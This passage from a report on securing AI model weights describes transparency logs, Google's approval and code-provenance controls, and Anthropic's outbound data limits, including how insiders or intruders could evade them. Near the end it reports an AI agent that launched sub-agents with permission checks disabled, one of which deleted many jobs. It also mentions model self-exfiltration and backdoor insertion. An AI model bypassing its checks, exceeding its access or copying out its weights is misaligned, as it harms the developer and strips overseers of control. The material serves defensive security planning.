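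A dishonest operator can keep two versions of a log, one that includes the entry about the copied model and one that omits it. The operator could show the full version to the engineer's manager, who remembers the copying, and the shortened version to the security team. Each version has a correctly signed root and passes its own consistency checks over time, so the manager and the security team would discover the deception only if they compared roots. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say that readers must treat each log as a trusted third party until other mechanisms remove the weakness.

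An outside witness is an organisation that records the last root it saw from a log. When the operator presents a new root, the witness checks the consistency proof and signs the root only if the new log extends the old one. The specification *tlog cosignature* defines this signature as a statement that the witness has made the check. Readers ignore any root that lacks enough witness signatures.

The number of signatures readers should require depends on how many witnesses might be corrupt. Suppose there are M witnesses and readers require signatures from N of them. To get two conflicting roots accepted, the operator needs two sets of N signatures, which must share at least 2N − M witnesses. Each shared witness has signed two contradictory histories, which an honest witness won't do, so the operator needs at least 2N − M corrupt witnesses. If readers require three signatures out of five, one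 corrupt witness may be enough. If they require four out of five, the operator must corrupt three, but readers can't accept new roots whenever two witnesses are offline.

Witnesses never need to see the entries, so a developer could use a rival company or a government institute as a witness without revealing who works on which model. The witness would learn only the root and the size of the log, which might hint at how busy the developer is. Witnesses can't tell whether the entries are legitimate, as transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* explains, so somebody who understands the entries still has to read them.

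Engineers are now designing systems in which a credential is useless without this evidence. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2025), a draft from the internet's main standards body, the IETF, describes a website certificate made up of the authority's signature on its log, signatures from outside parties and a proof that the log includes the certificate. An authority could not issue a valid certificate of this kind without logging it.

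Apple already uses a public tamper-evident log for Private Cloud Compute, the servers it announced in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes a hash of each software release in the log, and a phone sends data only to a server that proves, through hardware attestation, that it runs a listed release. The log protects users' data from secretly modified software but does not record who opens the model's weights. A developer could apply the same rule to its inference servers to stop an insider from quietly installing a version that copies the weights out of memory.

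### A log for access to weights

Someone who reads the log needs enough detail to compare it with records that other teams hold. A useful entry would contain the following.

| Contents of the entry | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Person or program, device and login session | Trace separate actions to one login and compare it with badge records |
| Hash and location of the copy opened | Notice someone reading an old backup or checkpoint |
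| Action requested, and whether the system allowed it | Find refused attempts and changes to permissions |
| Number of bytes read and their destination | Compare the figure with the network team's traffic meter |
| Approval and name of the approver | Ask the approver whether they really gave it |
| Time and running number | Notice late or missing entries |

The log should record the login session because investigators of the Microsoft intrusion could not easily connect the tokens that the hackers used. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that cloud companies link all tokens from one login and show the link in customers' logs. The log should also record changes to its own settings, such as the retention period that Sharp altered.

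The system that releases the weights should write the entry, because an intruder who controls an engineer's computer can stop that computer from reporting anything. Developers could also make the entry a condition of access. In Certificate Transparency, the log returns a signed receipt for each certificate it accepts, and the long-term aim is for browsers to refuse certificates that appear in no log. Similarly, a server that holds the decryption key for the weights could require a receipt before releasing the key. If the entry were later found to be missing, the receipt would be evidence against the log's operator. However, an outage of the log could stop a developer from starting its own models. Running several logs could reduce that risk.

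A log entry is most vulnerable while it exists only on the machine where the event took place. If a server sends its log to another system once an hour, an intruder with administrator rights may have most of an hour to delete the evidence. If the server sends each entry immediately, the intruder has to interfere with the logging before acting, and deleting the local logs afterwards, as xAI alleges its former engineer did, achieves little.

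A developer that does not want to share its log entries can send out only their hashes. The IETF's *CLL* (draft, August 2026) describes a log whose operator signs checkpoints, which summarize the log's current state, and sends them to an outside witness. The witness checks each checkpoint against earlier ones. This reveals very little, but while a hash can show that someone destroyed an entry, it cannot be used to recover the entry, so the developer also needs a full second copy of the log. If an intruder removes an entry before a checkpoint covers it, the witness will not detect the removal, so checkpoints should be frequent.

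NIST's catalogue of security controls includes a rule that organisations store audit records on a physically different system from the one that produced them, and another that two people approve before anyone moves or deletes audit records. An AI developer could apply both rules and also separate access administration from audit. The infrastructure team would run the servers that hold the weights, the security team would hold the log, and an outside auditor would keep the signed roots.

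These rules would have stopped Sharp from shortening the retention period alone, but they would do less against an attacker with Storm-0558's abilities. Someone who can forge one employee's login can probably forge another's and supply both approvals. If the infrastructure and security teams log in through the same identity system, a single stolen signing key could defeat the access list, the two-person rule and the separation between the teams. The log's custodians should therefore log in through a system with its own keys and administrators, even though staff would need a second set of credentials.

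An intruder may find it easier to stop a log than to alter it. A heartbeat is a short message that a machine sends at fixed intervals, even when nothing has happened, so that a missing message raises an alarm. NIST's catalogue also requires an alert when logging fails. Suppose each server sends a heartbeat every minute and the alarm sounds after three misses. An intruder who stops a server's messages then has about three minutes before the alarm, enough time to move 225 gigabytes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, or about a ninth of an illustrative two-terabyte model.

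Servers also stop sending heartbeats for harmless reasons. If a developer has 10,000 servers and each restarts or loses its connection once every 100 days, the security team will receive 100 alarms a day. It can remove most of these by having the maintenance team record planned restarts in advance. A heartbeat can't reveal an intruder who controls the server and keeps sending normal messages. The network team's own count of outgoing data is a better way to detect such an intruder.

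The Board recommends keeping the logs for a signing key for as long as the key is in use and for at least two years afterwards, with ten years or more for some of the most valuable records. If Storm-0558 took the key in April 2021, a policy of deleting every record after two years would have destroyed the evidence by the time the State Department raised the alarm in June 2023. The Board's rule would have preserved it, because the two years start only when the key is no longer in use.

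Weights do not expire as keys do, and a thief might use or sell them years later. A developer could start the two-year retention period when it deletes its last copy of a model, or when the model is no longer worth stealing. Storage is a weak reason to delete logs sooner, because a million one-kilobyte entries a day would fill about 3.7 terabytes in ten years, less than two copies of that two-terabyte model. Privacy is a better reason, because the log records what employees do all day. A hash tree helps protect privacy by letting the operator delete the text of old entries and keep their hashes, so the proofs for the remaining entries still work.

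### Entries that are false or missing

A tamper-evident log can show that an entry hasn't changed since it was written, but not that the entry was accurate. If someone opens the weights with a colleague's stolen login, the log will record the colleague's name, and the entry will pass every later check for tampering. The forged tokens would have caused this problem for any system that trusted Microsoft's login. Badge records, a call to the colleague or a list of issued tokens might reveal the error.

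Omissions are harder to find. An intruder who exploits a flaw in an inference server might copy the weights from its memory without sending a request to the storage system. The storage log would then have no entry for the copying but would still be consistent. To detect this, a developer needs a count from another source. If the storage log records that staff and servers read ten terabytes in a day, and the network meter records that twelve left the building, either the log is missing something or the building is sending out other data that somebody should be able to explain.

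People who run such logs often stop checking too early. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* separates checks on whether the operator is behaving from the check on whether the entries are safe to rely on. It warns that users who complete some of the checks can easily believe they have verified the whole log. Software libraries exist for the checks on the operator, but checking the entries takes knowledge of the particular system, such as which engineer had a reason to open which model.

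Most of Microsoft's customers lacked that knowledge. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed the mail-access log in detail, because it was enormous, and that smaller ones would struggle to do so. A log of access to weights should be more manageable. If 300 people each open or use the weights 20 times a day, they produce 6,000 entries a day, and a rule that flags one in a thousand gives the security team six to investigate. Automated systems would add many more entries, but their behaviour is more regular, so unusual requests should stand out. The team can test its own attention by having a colleague open a decoy copy of a model without warning and timing how long someone takes to call.

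## Requiring a second person and reviewed code: Google's production controls

Two-party authorization blocks a sensitive action until a second authorized person approves it, whereas a log records an access to the weights as it happens or afterwards. Google has described in detail how it enforces this rule on its production systems, the machines that run services such as Search and YouTube. It combines the rule with Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB), which checks that the programs on those machines come from code that a second engineer has reviewed. Google (2019) first described BAB publicly. Borg, the software that assigns Google's programs to machines, launches more than 4 billion containers (packaged programs) a week, according to Lees and Chuvakin's *How Google Does It* (2025).

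### Removing permanent access

The engineers who keep a service running traditionally belong to its production role, an identity that can read, change and delete the service's data and run code in its name. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), by two Google engineers, uses a simple calculation to explain why permanent membership becomes dangerous as a company grows. An on-call team has about 14 people, so 100 services need 1,400. If each person has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage by mistake, the chance of at least one outage is about 1.4% for one team and 75% for all 100.

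Google's alternative is to make engineers eligible for a role without giving them its powers. Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services* describes the procedure as of June 2024:

1. The engineer asks for temporary membership and gives a reason. For sufficiently sensitive services, the reason must refer to an emergency in progress.
2. Another authorized person approves or refuses the request.
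3. If the answer is yes, the engineer joins the role for a limited time, typically less than a day.
4. Google monitors what the engineer does with the grant. For its most critical services, such as the login system, a security team also audits every grant afterwards.

A stated reason for access is more useful if software can check it. *Design for Least Privilege*, a book chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues on Google's practice, recommends tying each request to a numbered ticket or case. A program can then confirm that the records an employee opened belong to the customer who asked for help. Similarly, a request to read a model checkpoint could name an approved experiment, and software could check that the experiment uses that checkpoint.

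Engineers can do most work without a grant by sending commands to a "safe proxy", a program that runs only permitted commands on their behalf. In Google's example, an engineer asks the proxy to stop a running program. The proxy logs the request, checks that the engineer belongs to the administrators' group, waits for approval from a separate group of leads, and then runs the command. The server refuses administrative commands from any other source, except in emergencies. Policies can exempt harmless commands, such as listing resource use, from approval. Approvers also see the exact command they are agreeing to, rather than having to guess what an engineer will do with a day's membership.

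### Why the program needs checking too

An engineer who needs approval to read a file can get around that requirement if they can replace the program that serves it. They could add a line to the program that sends a copy of the file elsewhere, and no approver would see a request because the program already has permission to read it. They could also replace the proxy with a version that never asks for approval.

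BAB closes this route. Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes the process as of May 2024:

1. An engineer proposes a change to the source code, and at least one other engineer reviews and approves it. Changes to a program's settings go through the same review.
2. A build system, isolated from the employees who use it, turns the source into a program. It signs a provenance record that lists the sources, the build settings and a hash of the result.
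3. When someone asks Borg to run the program, BAB compares the program and its settings with the policy for that service.
4. If they comply, Borg starts the program and gives it the cryptographic credentials it needs to reach data. Otherwise Borg refuses, even if the person asking has permission to deploy software.
5. At least once a day, BAB checks running programs against the current policies and notifies the service's owners of any that don't comply.

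The policies are also code, so nobody can relax one without a review. The check must cover build settings because a single compiler option can completely change how a program behaves, as Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues explain in *Deploying Code*.

Reviewed code is not enough without approval for commands. Czapiński and Wolafka point out that an engineer acting alone could still shut a service down or bring back an old version that passed review but has a known security flaw.

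Both rules depend on the systems that enforce them. An attacker could run unreviewed programs by taking over Borg's central controller, which consults BAB and issues the credentials, or by stealing the build system's signing key. Lees and Chuvakin note that a policy can require several signatures, for instance from the build system, a vulnerability scanner and a testing team, so that a compromised scanner isn't enough to approve a bad program. Extra signatures don't help if the controller that checks them is compromised.

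Spradlin and colleagues describe one way to avoid relying on a single build system. Several services rebuild the program from source, and the verifier accepts it only if enough of them produce an identical file. The Debian project uses this method, while Google trusts its own build service. An AI developer could use independent rebuilders for its inference software, but not easily for the weights, because repeating a training run is expensive and may not produce the same numbers.

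### The records and who can falsify them

Each step creates evidence that an investigator could compare with the storage log and the badge records. Google doesn't publish who administers each log store, so some entries in the last column are inferences from how the records work.

| Step | Record | Who could falsify or evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Request for access | Requester, reason, approver and duration | Someone who controls both people's accounts |
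| Command through a proxy | Caller, command, checks and approval | The proxy's administrators, if they also control its log |
| Emergency login to a machine | Central record of the login; transcript of the session | An expert user who disguises commands within the session |
| Code review | Author, reviewer and exact change | An administrator who can rewrite the code's history |
| Build | Signed provenance record | Anyone who can use the signing key |
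| Deployment | Code and settings used; any override | Administrators of the deployment system and its log |

According to Google Cloud, a central security team monitors exceptions to the deployment rules, and investigators work separately from the engineering and operations teams. Google also keeps the source code of deployed programs for at least 18 months. Linwei Ding's first uploads went unnoticed for 19 months, so a developer that wants to investigate old thefts of weights should probably keep its source code longer.

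### Applying the controls to weights

BAB covers services with access to user data and other sensitive information. A developer that classified model weights as sensitive could apply the same rules to them. Google builds its AI supply-chain security on BAB, according to its white paper *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (2024).

Most researchers can use a model through a proxy, a restricted interface that runs the model for them without giving them the weights. A researcher who needs the file could get access to one named checkpoint for a few hours. Inference servers must read the weights without a person approving each read, so the check on their software is more important than any approval rule.

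A developer sometimes has a good reason to send weights elsewhere, such as to a partner's data centre. The approver should see the checkpoint's hash and exact destination, and the approval should cover only that transfer. A general permission to export for the rest of the day would let the requester make a second copy for themselves.

An insider could train a model further to remove its refusals or to insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Reviewers can't check changed weights the way they check changed code, because nobody can predict what a model will do by reading billions of numbers. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* therefore recommends a provenance record for every new checkpoint, covering the data, the training software and the model that training started from. A second person can then review these inputs, and a program can check that the checkpoint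 came from them.

The white paper says that training often consists of improvised steps that no central configuration records, and that many training libraries let engineers "sideload" new data or code into a run already in progress. A record of the starting inputs would miss these additions. BAB also makes an exception for iterative machine-learning development, where Google uses unspecified "alternative controls" instead of human review before deployment. Google's best-documented safeguard is therefore least clear where researchers create and modify weights.

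If a setting controls the model's safety filter, BAB's rule that settings need review would stop one engineer from running the model without it. The service's policy could also list the checkpoints it may run. Some evaluators need a "helpful-only" model, which doesn't refuse requests. SLSA is an open standard based partly on BAB, and its *Source* specifies that an approval applies to one context, so moving approved code somewhere else requires another review. A similar rule would help contain a helpful-only model, because approval to run it on an isolated test network would not allow anyone to run it on a machine with internet access. The rule can't stop an authorized evaluator from asking the model for something harmful.

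### Google DeepMind's commitments

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) covers theft and unauthorized modification of weights. It recommends security levels that follow RAND's goals but not its specific measures.

| What the model can do | Recommended level | Measures that the level may include |
|---|---|---|
| Add to severe harm through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation | 2+ | Insider-risk teams, background checks, round-the-clock incident response |
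| Substantially accelerate AI development | 3 | Measures to prevent unilateral access and data exfiltration |
| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI | 4 | Isolation of the weights, stronger data centre security |

Preventing unilateral access first appears at level 3 of Google DeepMind's framework. A model that gave serious help to someone building a biological weapon would not, for that reason alone, require a second person's approval for access to its weights. Google DeepMind says its security may commonly exceed these levels, so it may already have such a rule, but the framework doesn't commit it to one. The company can also accept a model with less than the recommended security if it judges the existing protection adequate. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes level 2+ as an improvement but criticises the framework for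 relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

The framework also states that baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, deal effectively with insider misuse of models with these dangerous capabilities, and that no further measures are needed for now. That seems too confident, because Ding stole documents he had permission to open, and an employee could likewise misuse a model they have permission to run. The framework does provide for monitoring some high-risk internal uses, but mainly because the model itself might misbehave.

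### Collusion and approval by habit

Two insiders who work together can defeat a two-person rule. Spradlin and colleagues acknowledge that code review does not protect against collusion, or against an outsider who takes over several employees' accounts. The rule still helps because an insider needs a willing partner. If each of 300 people has a 0.1% chance of being willing to steal the weights, the chance that at least one is willing is 26%, but the chance that at least two are is only 3.7%. Those two would also have to find each other, and sounding out colleagues is risky. The calculation assumes that each person's willingness is independent of the others', which is wrong if a foreign government is recruiting inside the company or if one attacker is hijacking accounts. Choosing the approver at random would make collusion even harder.

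Careless approval is probably a more common problem. Barrett and colleagues say an approval system has little value if people can't say no, and warn that an engineer may not feel able to refuse a manager, a senior colleague or someone standing at their desk. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards and having someone independent audit a sample of approvals.

Short access grants give an inattentive approver more chances to notice an improper request. If approvers question only one improper request in ten, an insider who must renew access on 20 days has a 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88% chance of being questioned at least once, compared with 10% for an insider who needs only one approval. The true figure would be lower than 88%, because an approver who has already approved the same request many times is unlikely to examine it closely.

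Google has published little evidence of how careful its approvers are. It calls temporary grants for its most sensitive roles "exceedingly rare" but gives no count or refusal rate. Czapiński and Wolafka recommend tracking how often staff use emergency procedures when there is no emergency, but don't give Google's own figure. A developer could measure vigilance directly by sending approvers fake requests with poor reasons and counting how many they accept.

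### Approvers who share a weakness

Separate approvers may still fail at the same time. One reason, according to Barrett and colleagues, is that everyone in a large company tends to use the same centrally managed type of workstation, so an attacker who can break into one can probably break into several. Giving staff a second, more secure computer is expensive and hard to sustain. For very risky operations, Google instead has the requester also confirm the action on a specially secured phone. This protects against compromised workstations but not against a dishonest requester, so Barrett and colleagues recommend combining it with a second person's approval.

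A shared login provider is harder to deal with. Microsoft warns in its security guidance that attackers who take over identity or management systems can immediately use them against a company's most important assets. To protect its weights, a developer could require each approver to sign with a hardware key that the login provider's administrators cannot issue or replace.

A manager shared by the requester and the approver can put pressure on both. Choosing an approver from another department reduces that pressure, but an outsider may not know whether the request makes sense. Weights are exported rarely enough that a developer could ask both a close colleague of the requester and a member of the security team to approve each export.

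### Emergency overrides

During an outage, Google's first priority is to restore the service, so an engineer can use an emergency flag to run unreviewed code. BAB then logs the engineer's reason and a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies the central security team and the service's owners. This makes it difficult to use the flag secretly but does not prevent an engineer from using it. Emergency permission to restart a chatbot should therefore not include permission to read or export its weights.

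Google is stricter with its most critical services, where even emergency access needs another person's approval. The one exception is a lockout, when the normal controls have failed and staff cannot get in. One person may then log in alone, using keys that Google keeps offline on tamper-resistant hardware, and the system records the whole session. Barrett and colleagues also recommend limiting some emergency access to "panic rooms" with extra physical security, which would also create a record of entry to the room.

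An attacker might cause a failure to trigger an override. For outages of the approval service, Czapiński and Wolafka would let an engineer ask to act alone, with a reason, and they suggest that this should probably alert the security team. Spradlin and colleagues say that deployment checks often have to let programs through when the system that decides is down. Refusing access to weights until the system recovers would be safer, but the developer might then be unable to restart its own model.

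### Delay to research

Barrett and colleagues accept that waiting for approval can slow people down. If 300 people each used the weights 20 times a day and every use needed a one-minute review, approvers would spend 100 hours a day reviewing. One approval per person per day would take five hours, but approvers would know much less about what they were allowing. Proxies offer a better compromise because people can run routine experiments without approval and without direct access to the weights.

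The controls can also save time. Google estimated that its wider programme of automation, proxies and audited emergency access could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages it examined. Czapiński and Wolafka say the expected savings were significantly larger than the cost of adopting it. But the estimate covers accidents in running services and does not measure how much the controls would slow researchers who change their code many times a day.

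### AI agents as requesters and approvers

SLSA (2025) added a level for two-party review to its draft standard in April 2025. The specification requires two "trusted persons" to agree to each change and defines a trusted person as a human, so an AI agent can't be one of the two. If an agent submits a change under its own identity, two people must review it, but if an engineer submits the agent's work as their own, only one other person must. This gives developers who use agents heavily an incentive to submit the agents' work as their own.

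The standard lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot" from review, but only if no single person can influence its identity or code. Its examples are simple programs that move code between repositories or update software libraries. An agent that follows one engineer's instructions seems to fail this test, at least in spirit.

For access to data, Google's proxies accept requests from automated programs as well as people, so an AI agent could make a request, but another authorized member of staff approves it. There is good reason to keep human approval for access to weights, because Google DeepMind's framework lists a model exfiltrating itself among the threats. If one copy of a model asked to export the weights and another copy approved, the same flaw could affect both decisions. Letting an AI system veto requests would be safer than letting it approve them, because a refusal never gives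 anyone access, though people may review requests less carefully once they know a machine has checked them.

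## Limiting how fast data can leave: Anthropic's weight security

An attacker who controls two employees' accounts can get past a two-person rule and access the weights, but still has to get terabytes of data out. An outbound data limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time, which slows theft over the network. Anthropic announced such a limit in May 2025 as one of more than 100 security controls.

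### The controls Anthropic announced in 2025

The controls belong to ASL-3, the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. Its security goal is to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic adopted ASL-3 as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction, though it had not established that the model could do so.

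Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes four of the controls. Two-party authorization for the weights works much like Google's temporary grants, and the employee must also log in with a physical security key. An allowlist lets only approved software run on staff devices, and Anthropic expects this to block less sophisticated malware. Changes to code that protects the weights need cryptographic signatures and, in some cases, extra reviews. Claude helps review routine changes.

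The fourth control is the outbound limit. In its announcement, Anthropic called the limit preliminary and distinguished it from measures such as two-party authorization, which other security-conscious organisations already used.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten notable controls. The table groups them by what they protect. Anthropic doesn't publish who administers each one, so the last column is an inference about how an attacker might defeat a whole group at once.

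| Controls | What they do | What could defeat the group |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware security keys, approved devices, hourly re-authentication, two-party approval | Decide who may open the weights | Control of the login system |
| Cloud storage restrictions, rejection of requests from unapproved networks | Keep the weights, and requests for them, in approved places | A cloud administrator who can rewrite the policies |
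| Network segmentation, outbound data limits | Slow the movement of data between networks and out of them | An administrator of the network equipment |
| Software allowlist | Stops unapproved programs on staff devices | A flaw in an approved program |
| Centralized monitoring | Collects logs and flags unusual activity | A setting that stops machines from sending logs |

Four of the ten controls probably depend on the login system. Someone with a stolen signing key, like the hackers who broke into Microsoft's mail service, might get past several of them at once. The outbound limit would still apply, as long as its administrators log in some other way.

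### Attackers in and out of scope

Anthropic designed ASL-3 security to stop hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic excluded state programmes that target it specifically, as well as about ten non-state groups that have a state's resources and can exploit unknown software flaws.

ASL-3 covers "basic" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as employees without access to systems that process the weights, but not "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access permanently or can request it for a limited time. Until 14 May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only a narrower group, "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the policy history published by Anthropic (2026).

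The definition of a "sophisticated insider" depends on access, not skill. It covers everyone who can request use of the weights under the two-party rule. Linwei Ding created a false badge record at Google by lending his badge to an intern, and an Anthropic employee who did the same would count as sophisticated if they could make such a request. Anthropic therefore has a control aimed at sophisticated insiders but does not promise that it will stop them.

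### Policy and risk reports in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 to separate what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The version that took effect on 8 July 2026 keeps this division.

| What the models can do | Anthropic's own plan for security | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
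| Replace scarce experts in developing new types of such weapons | At least ASL-3 | Roughly RAND's SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Ambitious security research; central logs of all critical development work | Roughly SL4, plus controls on every insider, including the chief executive |

Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused to implement them while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of AI development. In explaining the rewrite, Anthropic added that some safeguards it had once envisaged, such as high robustness against misuse by states, would probably be difficult or impossible for it to achieve. The argument about competition is a reason not to promise SL4 unilaterally, but it doesn't reduce the current risk of a state stealing the weights.

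Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the appendix on weight security again treats sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new chains of unknown flaws as out of scope. In February Anthropic said that stopping such attackers would take more investment in security than it had yet achieved, and in August it added that no developer of leading models meets that bar. The admission is credible because companies rarely overstate their own weaknesses. It also fits security reviews that put Anthropic at or just below RAND's SL3, as Faisal reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026).

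Anthropic expects protecting its weights to get harder, according to ai.rud.is. It is adding computers at several providers whose security varies, and AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences are maturing. Anthropic's own safeguards also make theft more attractive, because stricter customer checks and models that are harder to imitate from their answers leave a thief fewer easy alternatives to taking the weights.

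The August report lists the same ten controls, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the outbound limit has a known gap.

### Why size helps the defender

Google's monitoring software was meant to recognise confidential documents, and Ding got past it by copying their contents into new files. An outbound limit counts bytes whether or not the traffic looks malicious, so a thief can't get past it by encrypting the weights, renaming the file or sending it to an innocent-looking address.

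The shortest time in which a thief can move a file is

T = S / R

where S is the size of the file and R is the permitted rate. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At 1 megabit per second, which is a million bits, it takes 8 million seconds to send, or about 93 days. At 10 megabits per second it takes about 9 days.

A thief may be able to make a smaller copy that still works well enough to be worth stealing. The developer can allow for this with a safety factor f, which is how many times smaller the copy might be, so that T = S / (f × R). Choosing f requires guessing what attackers can do, and the value of four in this table is only an illustration.

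| Permitted rate | Time for 1 terabyte | Time if the copy is four times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |

The limit protects the weights only if T is longer than D, the time the developer needs to notice the transfer and stop it. Rearranging the formula gives the highest safe rate, R = S / (f × D). This rate falls as D grows, so a limit is a poor substitute for fast detection. For a one-terabyte model and a safety factor of four, a team that reacts within a day can allow 23 megabits per second. If the team takes 17 days, as xAI says it did to notice the alleged copying of its files, the limit falls to 1.4 megabits per second. At Google's 19 months, it would be about 0.04 megabits per second, slower than a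 dial-up modem.

A bandwidth limit can speed up detection, though. A thief who uses the whole allowance crowds out legitimate traffic, and somebody is likely to complain that a transfer has stalled. But a careful thief would use only the spare capacity. If ordinary traffic fills 8 of 10 permitted megabits per second, the remaining 2 could move a terabyte in 46 days.

Anthropic's systems can also detect unusual bandwidth use and block the suspicious traffic. This part does need a judgement about what is normal, but only about volume. In 2025 Anthropic expected its limits to become low enough "over time" that a thief would find it very difficult to finish stealing the weights before someone noticed. Its 2025 and 2026 reports describe the control but don't give the rate, so nobody outside the company can calculate T for Claude. Anthropic said the work had already helped its security team detect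 and respond to attacks, because setting limits required finding out how data was leaving its systems.

### How low the limit can go

A company that sells answers over the internet cannot block all outgoing data. A thousand tokens take up roughly 4.5 kilobytes. If a group of inference servers produces 10,000 tokens a second, its answers need only 0.36 megabits per second, and a thief limited to that rate would need 257 days to send a terabyte. A popular service might run 1,000 such groups, whose combined answers would need 360 megabits per second, enough to send a terabyte in just over six hours.

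The developer therefore cannot set a single low limit for the entire service, but it can handle answers separately from other traffic. If all answers pass through a narrow gateway that forwards only text, the limit on other traffic from those servers can be close to zero. The billing system already counts the tokens each customer receives, so the network team can check whether the bytes leaving the gateway match that count. This comparison would not detect weights hidden inside ordinary answers. To find those, the developer needs to check the answers themselves.

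Outbound limits are harder to apply to research, because staff routinely move datasets, software and results. The extreme solution is an isolated, or "air-gapped", network with no outside connection, so that R is zero. In 2025 Anthropic described outbound limits as a step towards isolation. By May 2026, according to its safety roadmap, it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some inference systems in isolation soon. It had given less attention to the corresponding physical security, which matters more once the network route is closed.

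### Making the limit independent

The outbound limit should run on separate network equipment that all traffic has to cross and that the inference server cannot reconfigure. If the limit ran in the server's own software, an intruder who took over the server could remove it. The draft SL5 standard written in 2026 goes further and calls for enforcement in hardware.

A cloud administrator who could both read the weights and raise the limit could defeat both layers alone, as Nickolas Sharp did. The network team should therefore administer the limit, without having access to the weights, and log in through a system that the cloud administrators do not control. Raising the limit should require a second person's approval.

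A second team should measure outgoing data independently of the device that enforces the limit. If that device supplies the only count, an attacker who controls it can let the weights through and report little traffic. The security team could take its count from another point on the connection, using equipment from a different supplier, and compare it with the storage log.

Anthropic has had a related failure in another safeguard. From May 2025 to April 2026, traffic from the contractors who rate its models' answers ran without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the log of what they would have flagged, ai.rud.is reports, so for eleven months nobody saw a record that the filters were off. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. If one setting controlled both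 the outbound limit and its meter, switching off the limit would also switch off the record of what it would have caught, and Anthropic might have no transcripts to search afterwards.

Answers, backups, software updates, exported logs and staff laptops may each have their own route out, so the limit also needs to cover the total data leaving by all routes. If fifty routes each allow 10 megabits per second, an attacker could split a one-terabyte file across them and send it out in under four and a half hours without exceeding any individual limit. The limit should also cap the total over months, because a thief sending only 0.1 megabits per second would take a terabyte in about two and a half years.

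Exceptions are probably the weakest point. A developer has to send weights to its partners' data centres, and at 10 megabits per second each terabyte would take nine days, so somebody will ask for a faster route. A safe exception would allow a stated number of bytes to one destination, expire after the transfer, and be reported in advance to the team that reads the meter. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks, but did not describe any of the exceptions or bypasses.

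By January 2027, Anthropic aims to have comprehensive, centralized records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by insiders. Central records would make it easier to compare the meter with the storage log, but each team should still keep its original count, for the same reason as with Google's badge and login records.

### What an outbound limit misses

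A rate limit barely delays the theft of small secrets. If each of the 14,000 pages that Ding copied held 3 kilobytes of text, sending them all at 1 megabit per second would take about six minutes. A description of how to train a model is no larger. The key that decrypts the weights may be only 32 bytes long, and a thief who already has an encrypted copy, perhaps from an old backup, needs only that key.

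The limit has no effect on a thief who carries hardware out of the building. Carrying out a two-terabyte drive in ten minutes moves data at about 27 gigabits per second. Searches, locked racks and an inventory of drives are needed to prevent this. In October 2026 Anthropic added goals for physical security at data centres, explaining that these mattered more as it built its own.

Misusing a model where it is hosted may produce no unusual outgoing traffic. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential for sending questions to Anthropic's models. According to ai.rud.is, the key gave access to models including the restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. The contractors did not get the weights, and their questions and answers would have been far too small to trigger a bandwidth alarm.

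An incident inside Anthropic left even less evidence. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many jobs. The employee's AI use was neither logged nor automatically monitored, so Anthropic learned of the agents only from the deletions. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this. Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still does not cover all use of sensitive clusters.

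### The dispute over data-centre partners

Claude also runs in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was therefore violating its own standard, ASL-3, which requires protection against corporate espionage teams. With a senior executive's support, such a team at one of the three companies would have almost unlimited physical access to servers holding the weights. It would not need state backing or unknown software flaws, so the policy's exclusions for highly capable attackers did not seem to apply.

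Jason Clinton, who works on security at Anthropic, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments and had made no exceptions for cloud partners. He would not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka asked whether the protections would hold even if a partner's senior executives supported the theft. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the change of 14 May 2025, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

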